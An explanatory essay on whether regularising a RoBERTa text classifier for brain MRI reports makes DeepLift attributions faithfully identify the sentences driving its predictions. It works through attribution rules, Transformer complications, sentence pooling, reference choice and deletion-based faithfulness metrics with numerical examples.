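# Does regularising a text classifier make DeepLift point to the sentences that drive its predictions?

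## What the question asks

A text classifier is a program that takes a document and returns a label from a fixed list, for instance whether a medical report describes a given finding. Most text classifiers are neural networks, and people can't tell why a network gave a particular label by reading its millions of learned numbers. Attribution methods try to explain the label by giving each part of the input a score, called an attribution, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. One such method is DeepLift, which Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje introduced in 2017. It compares the output on the real document with the output on a neutral reference input and divides the difference among the words. Regularising a classifier means adding a term to its training objective that rewards some property other than fitting the labels. Some researchers report that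 when they regularise text classifiers to rely on a few sentences, DeepLift scores concentrate on the sentences people mark as evidence.

The question is motivated by a case from radiology. In *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons*, Tang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to extract findings from brain MRI reports. One finding was "mass effect", the displacement of brain tissue by something such as a tumour. One of their examples is a ten-sentence report whose correct label is "positive". The first sentence describes a downward displacement of the brain stem, and the seventh names mass effect. Either alone justifies the label. The other eight sentences cover fluid collections, a haematoma, enhancement of the membranes around the brain, and things the radiologist looked for but did not see.

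A classifier trained on labels alone classifies this report correctly, but DeepLift spreads its scores over the whole text. After regularised training, the scores concentrate on the sentences that describe the displacement. These include the opening sentence, which never uses the words "mass effect", even though the sentence-level hints used in training came from a keyword rule that picks out explicit mentions. Tang and colleagues comment that the regularised classifier "appears to leverage more information from right sentences". That is a claim about what the classifier uses, but the evidence for it in this example is a picture of scores. The main difficulty is justifying the step from the scores to the claim.

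The classifier was RoBERTa, a BERT-type model whose 125 million parameters make it very small by 2026 standards. Large language models now do the same kind of work. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), the open-weight model LLaMA 3.1, with no worked examples in its prompt, reached balanced accuracies of 87 to 96% on the visual rating scores in 947 reports. People still use small classifiers mainly because they are cheap and fast. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned BERT-type models matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four fixed-label benchmarks at much lower cost. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy comparison is more out of date than the cost comparison. Small open models also give access to their internal values, which DeepLift needs.

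### The classifier, its loss and its scores

RoBERTa is a Transformer, the network design that most language models share. It splits the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then recomputes each token's vector by mixing in the vectors of other tokens. The network calculates the mixing proportions, called attention weights, afresh for each input, and they add up to one for each token being updated. Through this mixing, the vector for "displacement" comes to include the information that the displacement is downward and concerns the brain stem.

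An extra token at the front, named CLS for "classification", corresponds to no word in the report. It too takes in information from all the other tokens, so its vector after the last of these layers serves as a summary of the report. A small output layer then converts that vector into one raw score per label. To get probabilities, the program takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Raw scores of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

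Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.13 if the report really is positive and 2.13 if it is negative. The loss doesn't measure which sentences the classifier relies on, so two classifiers that give the same probabilities on every training report have the same loss, even if one depends on the description of the brain stem and the other on the name of the referring clinic.

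Regularisation can break that tie. The training objective becomes

total loss = label loss + β × penalty

where the penalty is low when the classifier has the property its designers want, and the weight β sets how much label fit they will give up for it. Suppose one candidate classifier has a label loss of 0.13 and a penalty of 1.5, and another has a label loss of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.3. With β at zero the first is better. With β at 0.1 the totals are 0.28 and 0.23, and training favours the second. Tang and colleagues used two extra terms: one rewards attention to the marked sentences, and the other rewards uncertainty when those sentences are missing.

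An attribution is calculated separately, after the classifier is trained. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. Here the features are tokens, and DeepLift distributes the difference between the classifier's output on the report and its output on a reference input, usually the same report with every word replaced by a mask token. If the output is 0.88 on the report and 0.50 on the masked version, the token scores must add up to 0.38. To rank sentences, Tang and colleagues averaged the absolute scores of each sentence's tokens.

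Attribution scores depend heavily on the method used to compute them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that most attributions do not give causal effects, so a token's score need not equal the change in output that altering the token would cause. An attribution is better read as a claim about the classifier, which can be false, than as a measurement.

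### Concentration, plausibility and faithfulness

When someone reports that the scores "moved to the right sentences", the phrase can cover three separate claims.

The weakest claim is that the scores became concentrated, with a few sentences now holding most of the total, whichever sentences they are. Checking this takes only the scores. A stronger claim is that the scores gather on marked evidence, meaning the sentences identified as justifying the label by annotators or a rule used in their place. Checking this takes the scores and the annotations, but no knowledge of the classifier's internals. The claim that matches the word "drive" is that the scores gather on the sentences the classifier actually used. Checking this requires changing the classifier or its input and observing the effect.

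Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Both terms came from earlier work. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as accurate representation of the model's behaviour on a particular input, which has the advantage that behaviour can be observed. They also show that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Under either definition, faithfulness compares an explanation's scores with the classifier, while plausibility compares them with people's judgements.

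An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A hospital sends patients with suspected tumours through a neurosurgical intake, and every report from that intake opens with the same template phrase. Nearly all of these reports are positive for mass effect, so a classifier trained on the hospital's archive learns to rely on the phrase. It gives the following report a probability of 0.94 for "positive".

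| Sentence in the report | Share of the total attribution | Probability of "positive" without the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Neurosurgical intake protocol, standard series." | 5% | 0.22 |
| "There is leftward shift of the midline structures." | 85% | 0.93 |
| "The paranasal sinuses are clear." | 5% | 0.94 |
| "No acute infarct." | 5% | 0.94 |

The attribution is highly concentrated and plausible, since any radiologist would mark the midline shift as the evidence. But deleting the midline shift barely changes the output, while deleting the template phrase reverses the label, so the scores do not identify the text the classifier relies on. This mismatch is possible in principle because attribution methods are approximate and training can alter the quantities they use. Experiments are needed to determine how often it occurs in practice.

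The template resembles problems found in real data. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used notes from two sources, one with documented drug abuse in 41.1% of cases and the other in 19.8%. With rates that different, any wording typical of one source helps to predict the label. When the researchers raised the second source's share of positive cases at test time, ordinary classifiers fell behind classifiers that adjusted for the source, as one would expect if the ordinary ones had learned where a note came from. In a starker case from medical imaging, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* attributes most of the performance of such chest X-ray models to shortcuts, partly because the positive and negative images came from separate datasets.

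Scores can equally be faithful but implausible. If the scores in the table had put 85% on the template phrase, they would have looked implausible, but a developer would have learned that the classifier relied on it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) argues that highlights from salience methods, another name for attribution methods, may help people annotate text if they are merely plausible, but must be faithful to expose a shortcut.

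Scattered scores can also be faithful. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a newer BERT-type model to predict from discharge summaries whether a hospital stay would be long. They scored tokens with LIME, a method that deletes random words and fits a simple model to the results. Underscores, numbers, "no" and "and" were among the most frequent high scorers. The researchers treat this as a weakness of the explanations, and it may be, but it is equally possible that the classifier did use some of those tokens, in which case the scores were right. The same doubt applies to the MRI report. Regularised training produces a different classifier, so the scattered scores could have been accurate for the unregularised one.

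Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that an evaluation of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-provided labels, because both bring in what people think the model ought to do. This rule bears directly on the MRI work, since it means that agreement with marked evidence, however high, measures plausibility. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, take the same view of specialists' highlights in cancer pathology reports. They assume that the highlights are plausible because experts made them, but treat their faithfulness as untested.

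A related mistake is to assume that a classifier uses all the information it encodes. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) point out in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that language models encode linguistic features even when these are irrelevant to the task. The classifier in the invented hospital might well encode the midline shift in its vectors, even though the template phrase decides the label.

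Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, not as a yes-or-no property. They expect that a strictly faithful interpretation will probably never be found, since an interpretation simplifies and so loses information. It therefore makes sense to ask whether regularisation makes DeepLift's scores a *better* guide to what the classifier used, and by how much.

### Why a radiologist needs faithful scores

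Up to a point, someone who only wants to check a label does not need to know whether the classifier used the highlighted sentence. If the label is correct and the scores lead the radiologist to the midline shift, she reads the sentence, agrees and moves on, and the highlight has saved her time.

Scores that are plausible but not faithful cause trouble when the label is wrong, and catching wrong labels is the reason for checking. Suppose a report opens with the template phrase, and its only notable finding is that the ventricles, the fluid spaces of the brain, are slightly prominent. The classifier outputs "positive" because of the template. Plausible scores would highlight the remark about the ventricles, since people tend to mark that sort of sentence, and a busy reader may accept the label on that basis. Faithful scores would highlight the template phrase, and no radiologist would accept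 the name of a protocol as evidence of displacement. Tang and colleagues worry about a subtler error, in which a classifier infers mass effect from a diagnosis that the report mentions only as a hypothesis.

Checking some reports also has to justify trusting the ones nobody reads. In the cancer registry workflow that Metzner and colleagues describe, specialists reviewed about 10% of the reports that software had coded automatically. Trusting the other 90% means assuming that the software's way of reaching its answers works on those reports too. A reviewer who sees sensible highlights in the sample will naturally conclude that it does, but that is justified only if the highlights are faithful. In the invented hospital, the conclusion would be wrong as soon as the intake template changed.

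Some experimental evidence suggests that convincing explanations mislead clinicians. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. When the advice was wrong but its explanation was clinically accurate, participants tended to accept the error. The result does not transfer directly to sentence scores, because the explanations were written sentences and heat maps over images, and raters scored them for factual correctness, which is not quite the same as plausibility or faithfulness. It does suggest that clinicians cannot be relied on to notice that an answer is wrong when its explanation is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for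 the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

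## How DeepLift scores a sentence

To compute DeepLift scores for a report, a program runs the classifier twice, once on the report and once on the reference input, and records the value of every unit in the network both times. A unit is any one of the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The gap between a unit's two values is its difference from reference, written Δ. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the name summation-to-delta to the requirement that the inputs' contributions, written C, add up to the output's difference:

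C(x₁) + C(x₂) + … + C(xₙ) = Δy

This requirement fixes only the total, which can be divided in infinitely many ways, so DeepLift is defined mainly by its rules for dividing it.

The output y is normally the raw score for a label. The earlier example divided a difference in probabilities because that is easier to picture, but probabilities flatten out near 1, which distorts the contributions. Suppose the raw score is x₁ + x₂ and both inputs are zero in the reference, which gives a reference probability of 0.5. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and x₁ receives the whole difference of 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each receives 0.25, and the contribution of x₁ has halved even though x₁ has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore use raw scores. When there are several labels, they also subtract from each contribution that input's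 average contribution across all labels, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

The program works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. For each connection it computes a multiplier, which is the contribution per unit of change in the input:

m(x→y) = C(x) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. The difference is that a multiplier covers the whole distance from the reference to the real input. Multipliers also obey a chain rule like the one for gradients. To get from an input x to the output y through a layer of units h, the program multiplies along each path and adds up the paths:

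m(x→y) = sum over h of m(x→h) × m(h→y)

One backward pass therefore gives the contributions of all the inputs.

DeepLift uses two rules to calculate the multipliers for single steps. The Linear rule applies when a unit is a weighted sum of its inputs, and it uses the weights as the multipliers. The Rescale rule applies when a unit is a nonlinear function of one input, and it uses the ratio of the two differences, Δ(output)/Δ(input). When Δ(input) is close to zero, the ratio would be unstable, so the rule uses the gradient instead.

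A small network shows the rules at work. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if a report contains the first or the second of two phrases and 0 if it does not, and let

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Either phrase is enough to bring y to 1. The reference is (0, 0) and the real input is (1, 1).

| Step | Value on the reference | Value on the input | Difference | Multiplier from the step before |
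| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 for each input |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 | (−1)/(−2) = 0.5 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The multiplier from each input to y is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input moved by 1, so each contributes 0.5, and the contributions add up to Δy = 1.

Input-times-gradient, an older method that multiplies each input by the gradient of the output, gives both phrases zero here. At (1, 1) the ReLU receives −1 and sits on its flat side, so a tiny change in either input does nothing. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient over points on the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplying by the distance travelled. Along the first half of this line the gradient is 1 and along the second half it is 0, so each phrase gets 0.5, as with DeepLift. LIME needs no gradients at all: the coefficients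 of the simple model that it fits to random deletions serve as the scores. (Deleting only one phrase from the example would leave y at 1, a complication of redundant evidence that matters for what "drive" means.)

Speed is a large part of DeepLift's appeal. Tang and colleagues needed 0.3 GPU hours to rank sentences in their relation-extraction data with DeepLift, compared with 2.5 for Integrated Gradients (30 points per line) and 14 for LIME (100 samples per document).

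Another weakness of gradients is that they change abruptly at thresholds. Suppose a unit outputs 0 up to x = 10 and x − 10 above that. Just below the threshold, input-times-gradient gives x a score of 0. At x = 11, it gives x a score of 11 and the unit's constant term a score of −10, although the output is only 1. DeepLift, with a reference of zero, gives x a score of 1 at x = 11, and this score rises smoothly from 0 as x passes the threshold.

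### When two clues matter only together

The Rescale rule can still mislead. Suppose a label requires both a mass and a displacement, and a network computes the smaller of two clue strengths as

y = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the output is 1. The ReLU receives 2 and returns 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. The first clue contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU. DeepLift therefore gives the first clue a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, even though the output would have been 0 without the first clue.

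Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the positive and negative changes arriving at a unit, here +3 and −1, and averages the effect each has when added before the other and after it. The +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if added before the −1 and by 2 if added after, an average of 2.5. The −1 changes the output by 0 if added before the +3 and by −1 if added after, an average of −0.5. The first clue now contributes 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the second contributes 0.5.

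Their experiments also showed this difference. They trained a network on simulated DNA in which one label required two short patterns to appear together. Rescale, Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient occasionally missed one of the two patterns, and using RevealCancel in the last layers corrected this. RevealCancel can also assign credit to noise that never crossed a unit's threshold, so they kept Rescale in the earlier layers.

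People who apply DeepLift to text often have no such choice, because Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library for PyTorch, implements only the Rescale rule. If a label depends on both a sentence that mentions a mass and one that describes what the mass displaces, Rescale may credit only one of them.

### What changes in a Transformer

In a text classifier, the inputs are the numbers in each token's initial vector, and a token's score is the sum of its numbers' contributions. The 2017 rules handle weighted sums and functions of one number, but a Transformer also contains steps that are neither.

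Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the text. It multiplies each attention weight by a "value" vector computed from the attended token, and the weight itself comes from the product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Suppose a weight rises from 0.1 on the reference to 0.5 on the report, while one entry in the value vector rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises by 1.4, from 0.1 to 1.5. Multiplying each factor's change by its plain gradient at the report gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for the weight and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for the entry. These add up to 2.2 instead of 1.4 because both include the part of the change that occurs only because both factors changed.

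Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, use a symmetric rule that splits this shared part equally. For a product ab with reference values a⁰ and b⁰,

C(a) = b⁰Δa + ½ΔaΔb  and  C(b) = a⁰Δb + ½ΔaΔb

In the example the weight gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the value gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which add up to 1.4.

Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one, causes a worse problem because each weight depends on every token's score. When one token's score rises, another token can lose weight even though its own score barely changes. The Rescale ratio then divides the change in weight by a number close to zero. A user apparently ran into this problem in 2020 after rewriting a BERT model so that Captum's DeepLift would apply Rescale to the softmax. According to the bug report copied in Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init*, the gap between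 the summed attributions and the output difference went from about −1.9 to about −12 million. On another BERT model, a normalisation step cut the gap from 1.3 million to −8.5 and brought the ranking close to that of Integrated Gradients. Even a gap of −1.9 is large compared with raw scores such as the 2 and 0 in the earlier example.

Layer normalisation is the remaining difficulty. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each number in the vector and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each output number depends on every input number.

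Common software does not apply DeepLift's rules to much of this. PyHealth, a library for machine learning on health data, applies Rescale to activation functions that act on one number at a time and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. For years Captum attached its rules only to named modules in a model's code, so it missed operations written as plain function calls. According to Captum's FAQ, users should rewrite such calls as modules. The user in the 2020 report had to do so for the softmax, and noted that the model's hidden activations still had the same problem.

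Wherever the software keeps the gradient, the multiplier is the gradient. If that happens at every bend in the network, DeepLift reduces to

gradient × (input − reference)

which is input-times-gradient with a different starting point, and exactly input-times-gradient when the reference is zero. DeepLift scores for BERT-type models from around 2021 may therefore have been much closer to gradient scores than the name suggests. That would fit the experience of Tang and colleagues, for whom DeepLift and a method they call Input Gradient found marked evidence about equally well.

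Captum's code has since changed, and by June 2026 it included the symmetric rule for products and divisions, a matching rule for matrix multiplication, and a softmax broken down into exponentials, a sum and a division. It has no special rule for layer normalisation or for fused attention, which computes the whole attention step in one call, so both keep the plain gradient. Two people can therefore run "DeepLift" on the same classifier and get different scores because their library versions differ or because only one copy of the model uses fused attention. Captum can return the amount by which a run departs from summation-to-delta, and a study that relies on DeepLift should report it.

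### Newer propagation rules

Most recent work on this problem concerns a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output itself back through the layers, whereas DeepLift passes back a difference from reference, but both have the same problems. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) attributed input-times-gradient's failure to preserve the total to attention heads and layer normalisation. It treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass, so each attention head becomes a weighted sum, which the ordinary linear rule can handle.

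The drawback is that a word gets no credit for changing where the network attends. Researchers still disagree about whether to accept this. *Playing the network backward* (2026) contrasts rules that send credit only through the value vectors with AttnLRP, a 2024 method that also sends it through the softmax and the query–key product. Even AttnLRP stays close to gradient methods. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that a program can implement AttnLRP's rules as input-times-gradient after altering only the non-linear layers.

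One comparison favours the simpler treatment. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared the scores with the effect of deleting one token at a time. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 with AttnLRP and 0.52 with a variant that bypasses the softmax, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. Deletion is an imperfect standard, as the two-phrase example showed, but a gain this large suggests that credit sent through the softmax is often misplaced.

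Other work tries to get the sum right for any architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines LRP rules for elementary operations, because there is no limit to the number of possible modules but they reuse the same operations. Captum's new DeepLift code takes a similar approach. Kakati and Puhan go further for VMamba, an image classifier that uses a running memory in place of attention. Their DeepLift-style rules keep the sum exact to within rounding error, even through layer normalisation.

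They also warn that an exact sum does not establish faithfulness. When they tested their scores by replacing the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, the scores beat those of an LRP method designed for the same family of networks, but this advantage disappeared when they used a blurred version of the image instead. In the example with two joint clues, Rescale's contributions of 0 and 1 add up exactly, even though Rescale gives one of the clues no credit.

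### From token scores to sentence scores

DeepLift scores each token, so ranking sentences requires combining their token scores. Tang and colleagues average the absolute values, but other methods can reverse the order. Suppose sentence A has four tokens with scores of 0.6, −0.2, 0 and 0, and sentence B has ten tokens with scores of 0.1 each. Averaging the absolute values ranks A first, at 0.2 to B's 0.1, while summing them ranks B first, at 1.0 to A's 0.8.

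| Pooling rule | Sentence A | Sentence B | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.0 | B |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 | 1.0 | B |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | tie |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| Largest absolute value | 0.6 | 0.1 | A |

The sum of a sentence's token scores has the clearest meaning. If the token scores add up to the output difference, the sentence scores do too, so each is that sentence's share of the difference. The drawback is that long sentences can accumulate small amounts over more tokens.

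Averaging removes that advantage but favours short sentences instead. In the MRI example, the sentence about the displaced brain stem has 28 words, while "There is no evidence an acute infarct" has seven. If both had the same total of absolute scores, and tokens matched words, the infarct sentence would have an average score four times as high. Taking absolute values also discards direction, so a sentence that pushes the classifier away from its label ranks as high as one that pushes equally hard towards it. That may be acceptable for finding text that affects the prediction in either direction, but it is less suitable for finding the evidence *for* a label.

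Sentence scores have practical advantages over token scores. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared the two for four BERT-type models on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They mainly used SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect when added to many subsets of the other features. To score sentences, they dropped whole sentences at a time.

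One of their tests compared two copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting values. With BERT on film reviews, both copies had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases, but never the same top quarter of tokens. Sentences were more stable than tokens in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the four exceptions were all on the Wikipedia data.

A second test compared the trained classifier with one whose upper layers had random weights. A good method should produce quite different scores for the two. The top sentences had no overlap in 49% of film reviews, compared with 8% for tokens. The 49% is limited evidence because small sets often have no overlap by chance. Two random picks of two sentences out of ten have none in common 62% of the time. Chance does not similarly explain the 53% in the first test, because two such picks match exactly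 only once in 45 times.

DeepLift's sentence scores are pooled from token scores, though, and the results for pooled scores were weaker. When Zafar and colleagues summed SHAP's token scores into sentence scores, the sentence rankings often varied more from run to run than the token rankings did. DeepLift has no such sampling noise, so Integrated Gradients is a closer comparison. Its sentence scores did better than its token scores in most comparisons of the two trained copies, but worse in the test against random weights. Zafar and colleagues also limit summing to methods whose scores add up to the output, which DeepLift's may not do in a Transformer.

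Crowd workers then labelled texts with either no highlights or 10% of the text highlighted. On film reviews, their accuracy was 87% with no highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. On the harder Wikipedia task, it was 62%, 65% and 61%, respectively. The advantage of sentences over tokens did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance in either task.

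### The reference, before and after retraining

DeepLift scores an input by comparing it with a reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues used all zeros for images of handwritten digits, because the background is zero. For DNA, they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the scores over shuffled copies of the sequence. Choosing a reference is harder for text, which has no natural blank. Tang and colleagues replaced the words with mask tokens, and Zafar and colleagues used the token for unknown words. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) also used mask tokens, except with GPT-2, which has no mask token, so they used its end-of-sequence token instead. Captum uses zeros if the user doesn't specify a reference, but a vector of zeros may not correspond to any token.

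None of these is guaranteed to be neutral for a particular classifier. In the earlier example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), suppose the network represents the supposedly blank token as half of the first phrase. The reference is then (0.5, 0), and its output is 0.5. On the same input of (1, 1), the Rescale rule gives the first phrase 0.17 and the second 0.33. The two phrases tied before, and the second now scores twice as high, although the classifier and the report are the same.

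Retraining can also change the classifier's output on the reference text, even when the text itself stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a raw score of 2.0 on a report and 0.8 on the masked version used as the reference. DeepLift then distributes the difference of 1.2. If regularised training leaves the report's score at 2.0 but lowers the masked version's score to 0, DeepLift distributes 2.0 instead, so the DeepLift scores grow even though the classifier's output on the report is unchanged.

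One of the terms that Tang and colleagues used probably has this effect, because it rewards uncertainty when the marked sentences are missing. A fully masked report also lacks those sentences, so training may well push the reference output towards equal probabilities. Classifiers differ in how they respond to masks. Edin and colleagues measured the average change in output as a text's words are masked one after another, in the order that makes this change largest. On the same dataset, this maximum averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

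Converting scores to shares of the total removes the change in overall size. But each Rescale multiplier depends on the unit's value on the reference, so a change in that value can still shift credit between sentences. Reporting the reference output before and after training, and repeating the analysis with several references, would show how much a result depends on the reference.

Scores can shift even when the reference output stays put. Compare the two-phrase network with a retrained version:

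y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 3x₁ − x₂)

Both networks output 0 when neither phrase is present and 1 when either or both are, so they agree on every possible report, on the reference, and after any deletion. For a report with both phrases, DeepLift scores the phrases 0.5 and 0.5 in the first network but 0.75 and 0.25 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. If x₁ stood for a marked sentence, moving from the first network to the second would raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 without changing how the classifier responds to the presence or absence of either sentence.

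## What it means for a sentence to drive a prediction

A sentence can be enough for a prediction, it can be indispensable to it, or it can be one of several things that push the output the same way. People use "drive" for all of these, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. The differences are easiest to state for a fixed classifier, a fixed report and the label that the classifier predicts for the whole report:

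- A set of sentences is *sufficient* if the classifier still predicts the label when it receives only those sentences.
- A set of sentences is *necessary* if the classifier stops predicting the label when it receives the report without them.
- A sentence *contributes* if adding it to some selection of the other sentences changes the probability of the label.

These differ when a report states its finding twice. Suppose a report has four sentences. The first describes downward displacement of the brain stem, the second names mass effect, the third rules out an infarct and the fourth describes clear sinuses. The last two have no effect on the classifier.

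| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- |
| Whole report | 0.96 |
| Report without the displacement sentence | 0.94 |
| Report without the mass-effect sentence | 0.92 |
| Report without either | 0.08 |
| Displacement sentence alone | 0.92 |
| Mass-effect sentence alone | 0.94 |

Removing either sentence alone changes little, so neither is necessary, but removing both reverses the label, so at least one of them is necessary. Each is sufficient alone. If the classifier instead required both a sentence about a mass and another about what the mass displaces, each sentence would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

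Both sentences also contribute to the prediction, by amounts that depend on which other sentences are present. The displacement sentence raises the probability by 0.84 when there is no other evidence and by 0.02 when the mass-effect sentence is present. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, averages these gains over every order in which the sentences could be added. It is 0.43 for the displacement sentence and 0.45 for the mass-effect sentence, which add up to the whole difference of 0.88. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), each term in a Shapley average measures how sufficient a feature is relative to one subset of the others.

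In logic, "A is sufficient for B" and "B is necessary for A" are the same statement. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this equivalence does not hold for causes. A necessary cause is roughly a "but-for" cause, meaning that the outcome would not have occurred without it. Neither sentence in the example is a but-for cause of the label, although together they account for it.

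The choice of meaning matters in practice. Either sentence will do for a reader who only wants evidence for the label. But if the radiologist later withdraws the displacement sentence, a reader may want to know whether the label will change. An explanation that highlights only that sentence suggests that it will, although the table shows that it won't. Tang and colleagues' rule of adding top-ranked sentences until the prediction returns tests sufficiency, so it can't show whether removing a sentence would change the label.

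DeepLift's contributions don't exactly match any of the three definitions. The two-phrase network and its retrained version respond identically to every combination of phrases, so each phrase has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both, but their DeepLift scores differ. A higher DeepLift score therefore doesn't show that a sentence has become more sufficient, more necessary or a larger contributor in the Shapley sense. Showing that requires tests that change the input.

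The results of such tests depend on how a sentence is removed. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing the absent features with reference values and averaging over inputs that share the remaining features. The two methods agree in general only if the features are independent, and sentences in a report are not. A report that describes a displaced brain stem probably also mentions mass effect, so if the experimenter removed the sentence about mass effect, averaging over such reports would tend to put it back.

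Sufficiency also has a stricter version. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) holds one feature fixed, varies all the others, and measures how often the output changes. The displacement sentence is sufficient when the rest of the report is blank, but it may not be when the rest includes "The displacement seen in March has resolved."

### Scoring an explanation by deletion

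The usual deletion scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with marked evidence. Let x be the text, r the top-scored part of it, and p the probability of the label that the classifier predicts for the whole text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better because deleting the top-scored text should weaken the prediction, and lower sufficiency is better because that text should support the prediction by itself. If r is the displacement sentence, comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.04. If r is the sentence about the infarct, the values are 0 and 0.88. In this example, sufficiency clearly separates true evidence from an irrelevant sentence, but comprehensiveness hardly does.

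Both scores depend on how much text r contains, so researchers often average over several cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. The average is known as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. In the version that Edin and colleagues use, the program deletes the N parts of a text one after another:

AOPC = (1/N) × sum over i = 1 … N of [p(x) − p(x without the first i parts)]

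Deleting from the highest score downwards gives comprehensiveness, and deleting from the lowest score upwards gives sufficiency. For the four-sentence report, three rankings give these results:

| Ranking, highest score first | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement, mass effect, infarct, sinuses | 0.665 | 0.230 |
| Displacement, infarct, sinuses, mass effect | 0.235 | 0.250 |
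| Infarct, sinuses, displacement, mass effect | 0.225 | 0.670 |

The middle ranking places one of the two redundant sentences high and the other last. Its sufficiency is close to the best in the table, but its comprehensiveness is close to the worst. An attribution that concentrates on one sufficient sentence can therefore appear very good or very poor, depending on whether a study reports sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

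Annotators may also leave redundant evidence unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues note that the marked evidence should be sufficient for the label but may not be complete, so they collected exhaustive markings for some of their test data. If an annotator marks only the mass-effect sentence, a score that faithfully credits the displacement sentence will count as a plausibility error.

In one of their results, plausibility and the deletion scores rank two methods differently. On film reviews, attention weights agreed best with the marked evidence, scoring 0.417 on a ranking measure to LIME's 0.280. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 to 0.129, and slightly better sufficiency. All the scores came from the same BERT-based classifier, so differences between classifiers can't explain why the rankings differ.

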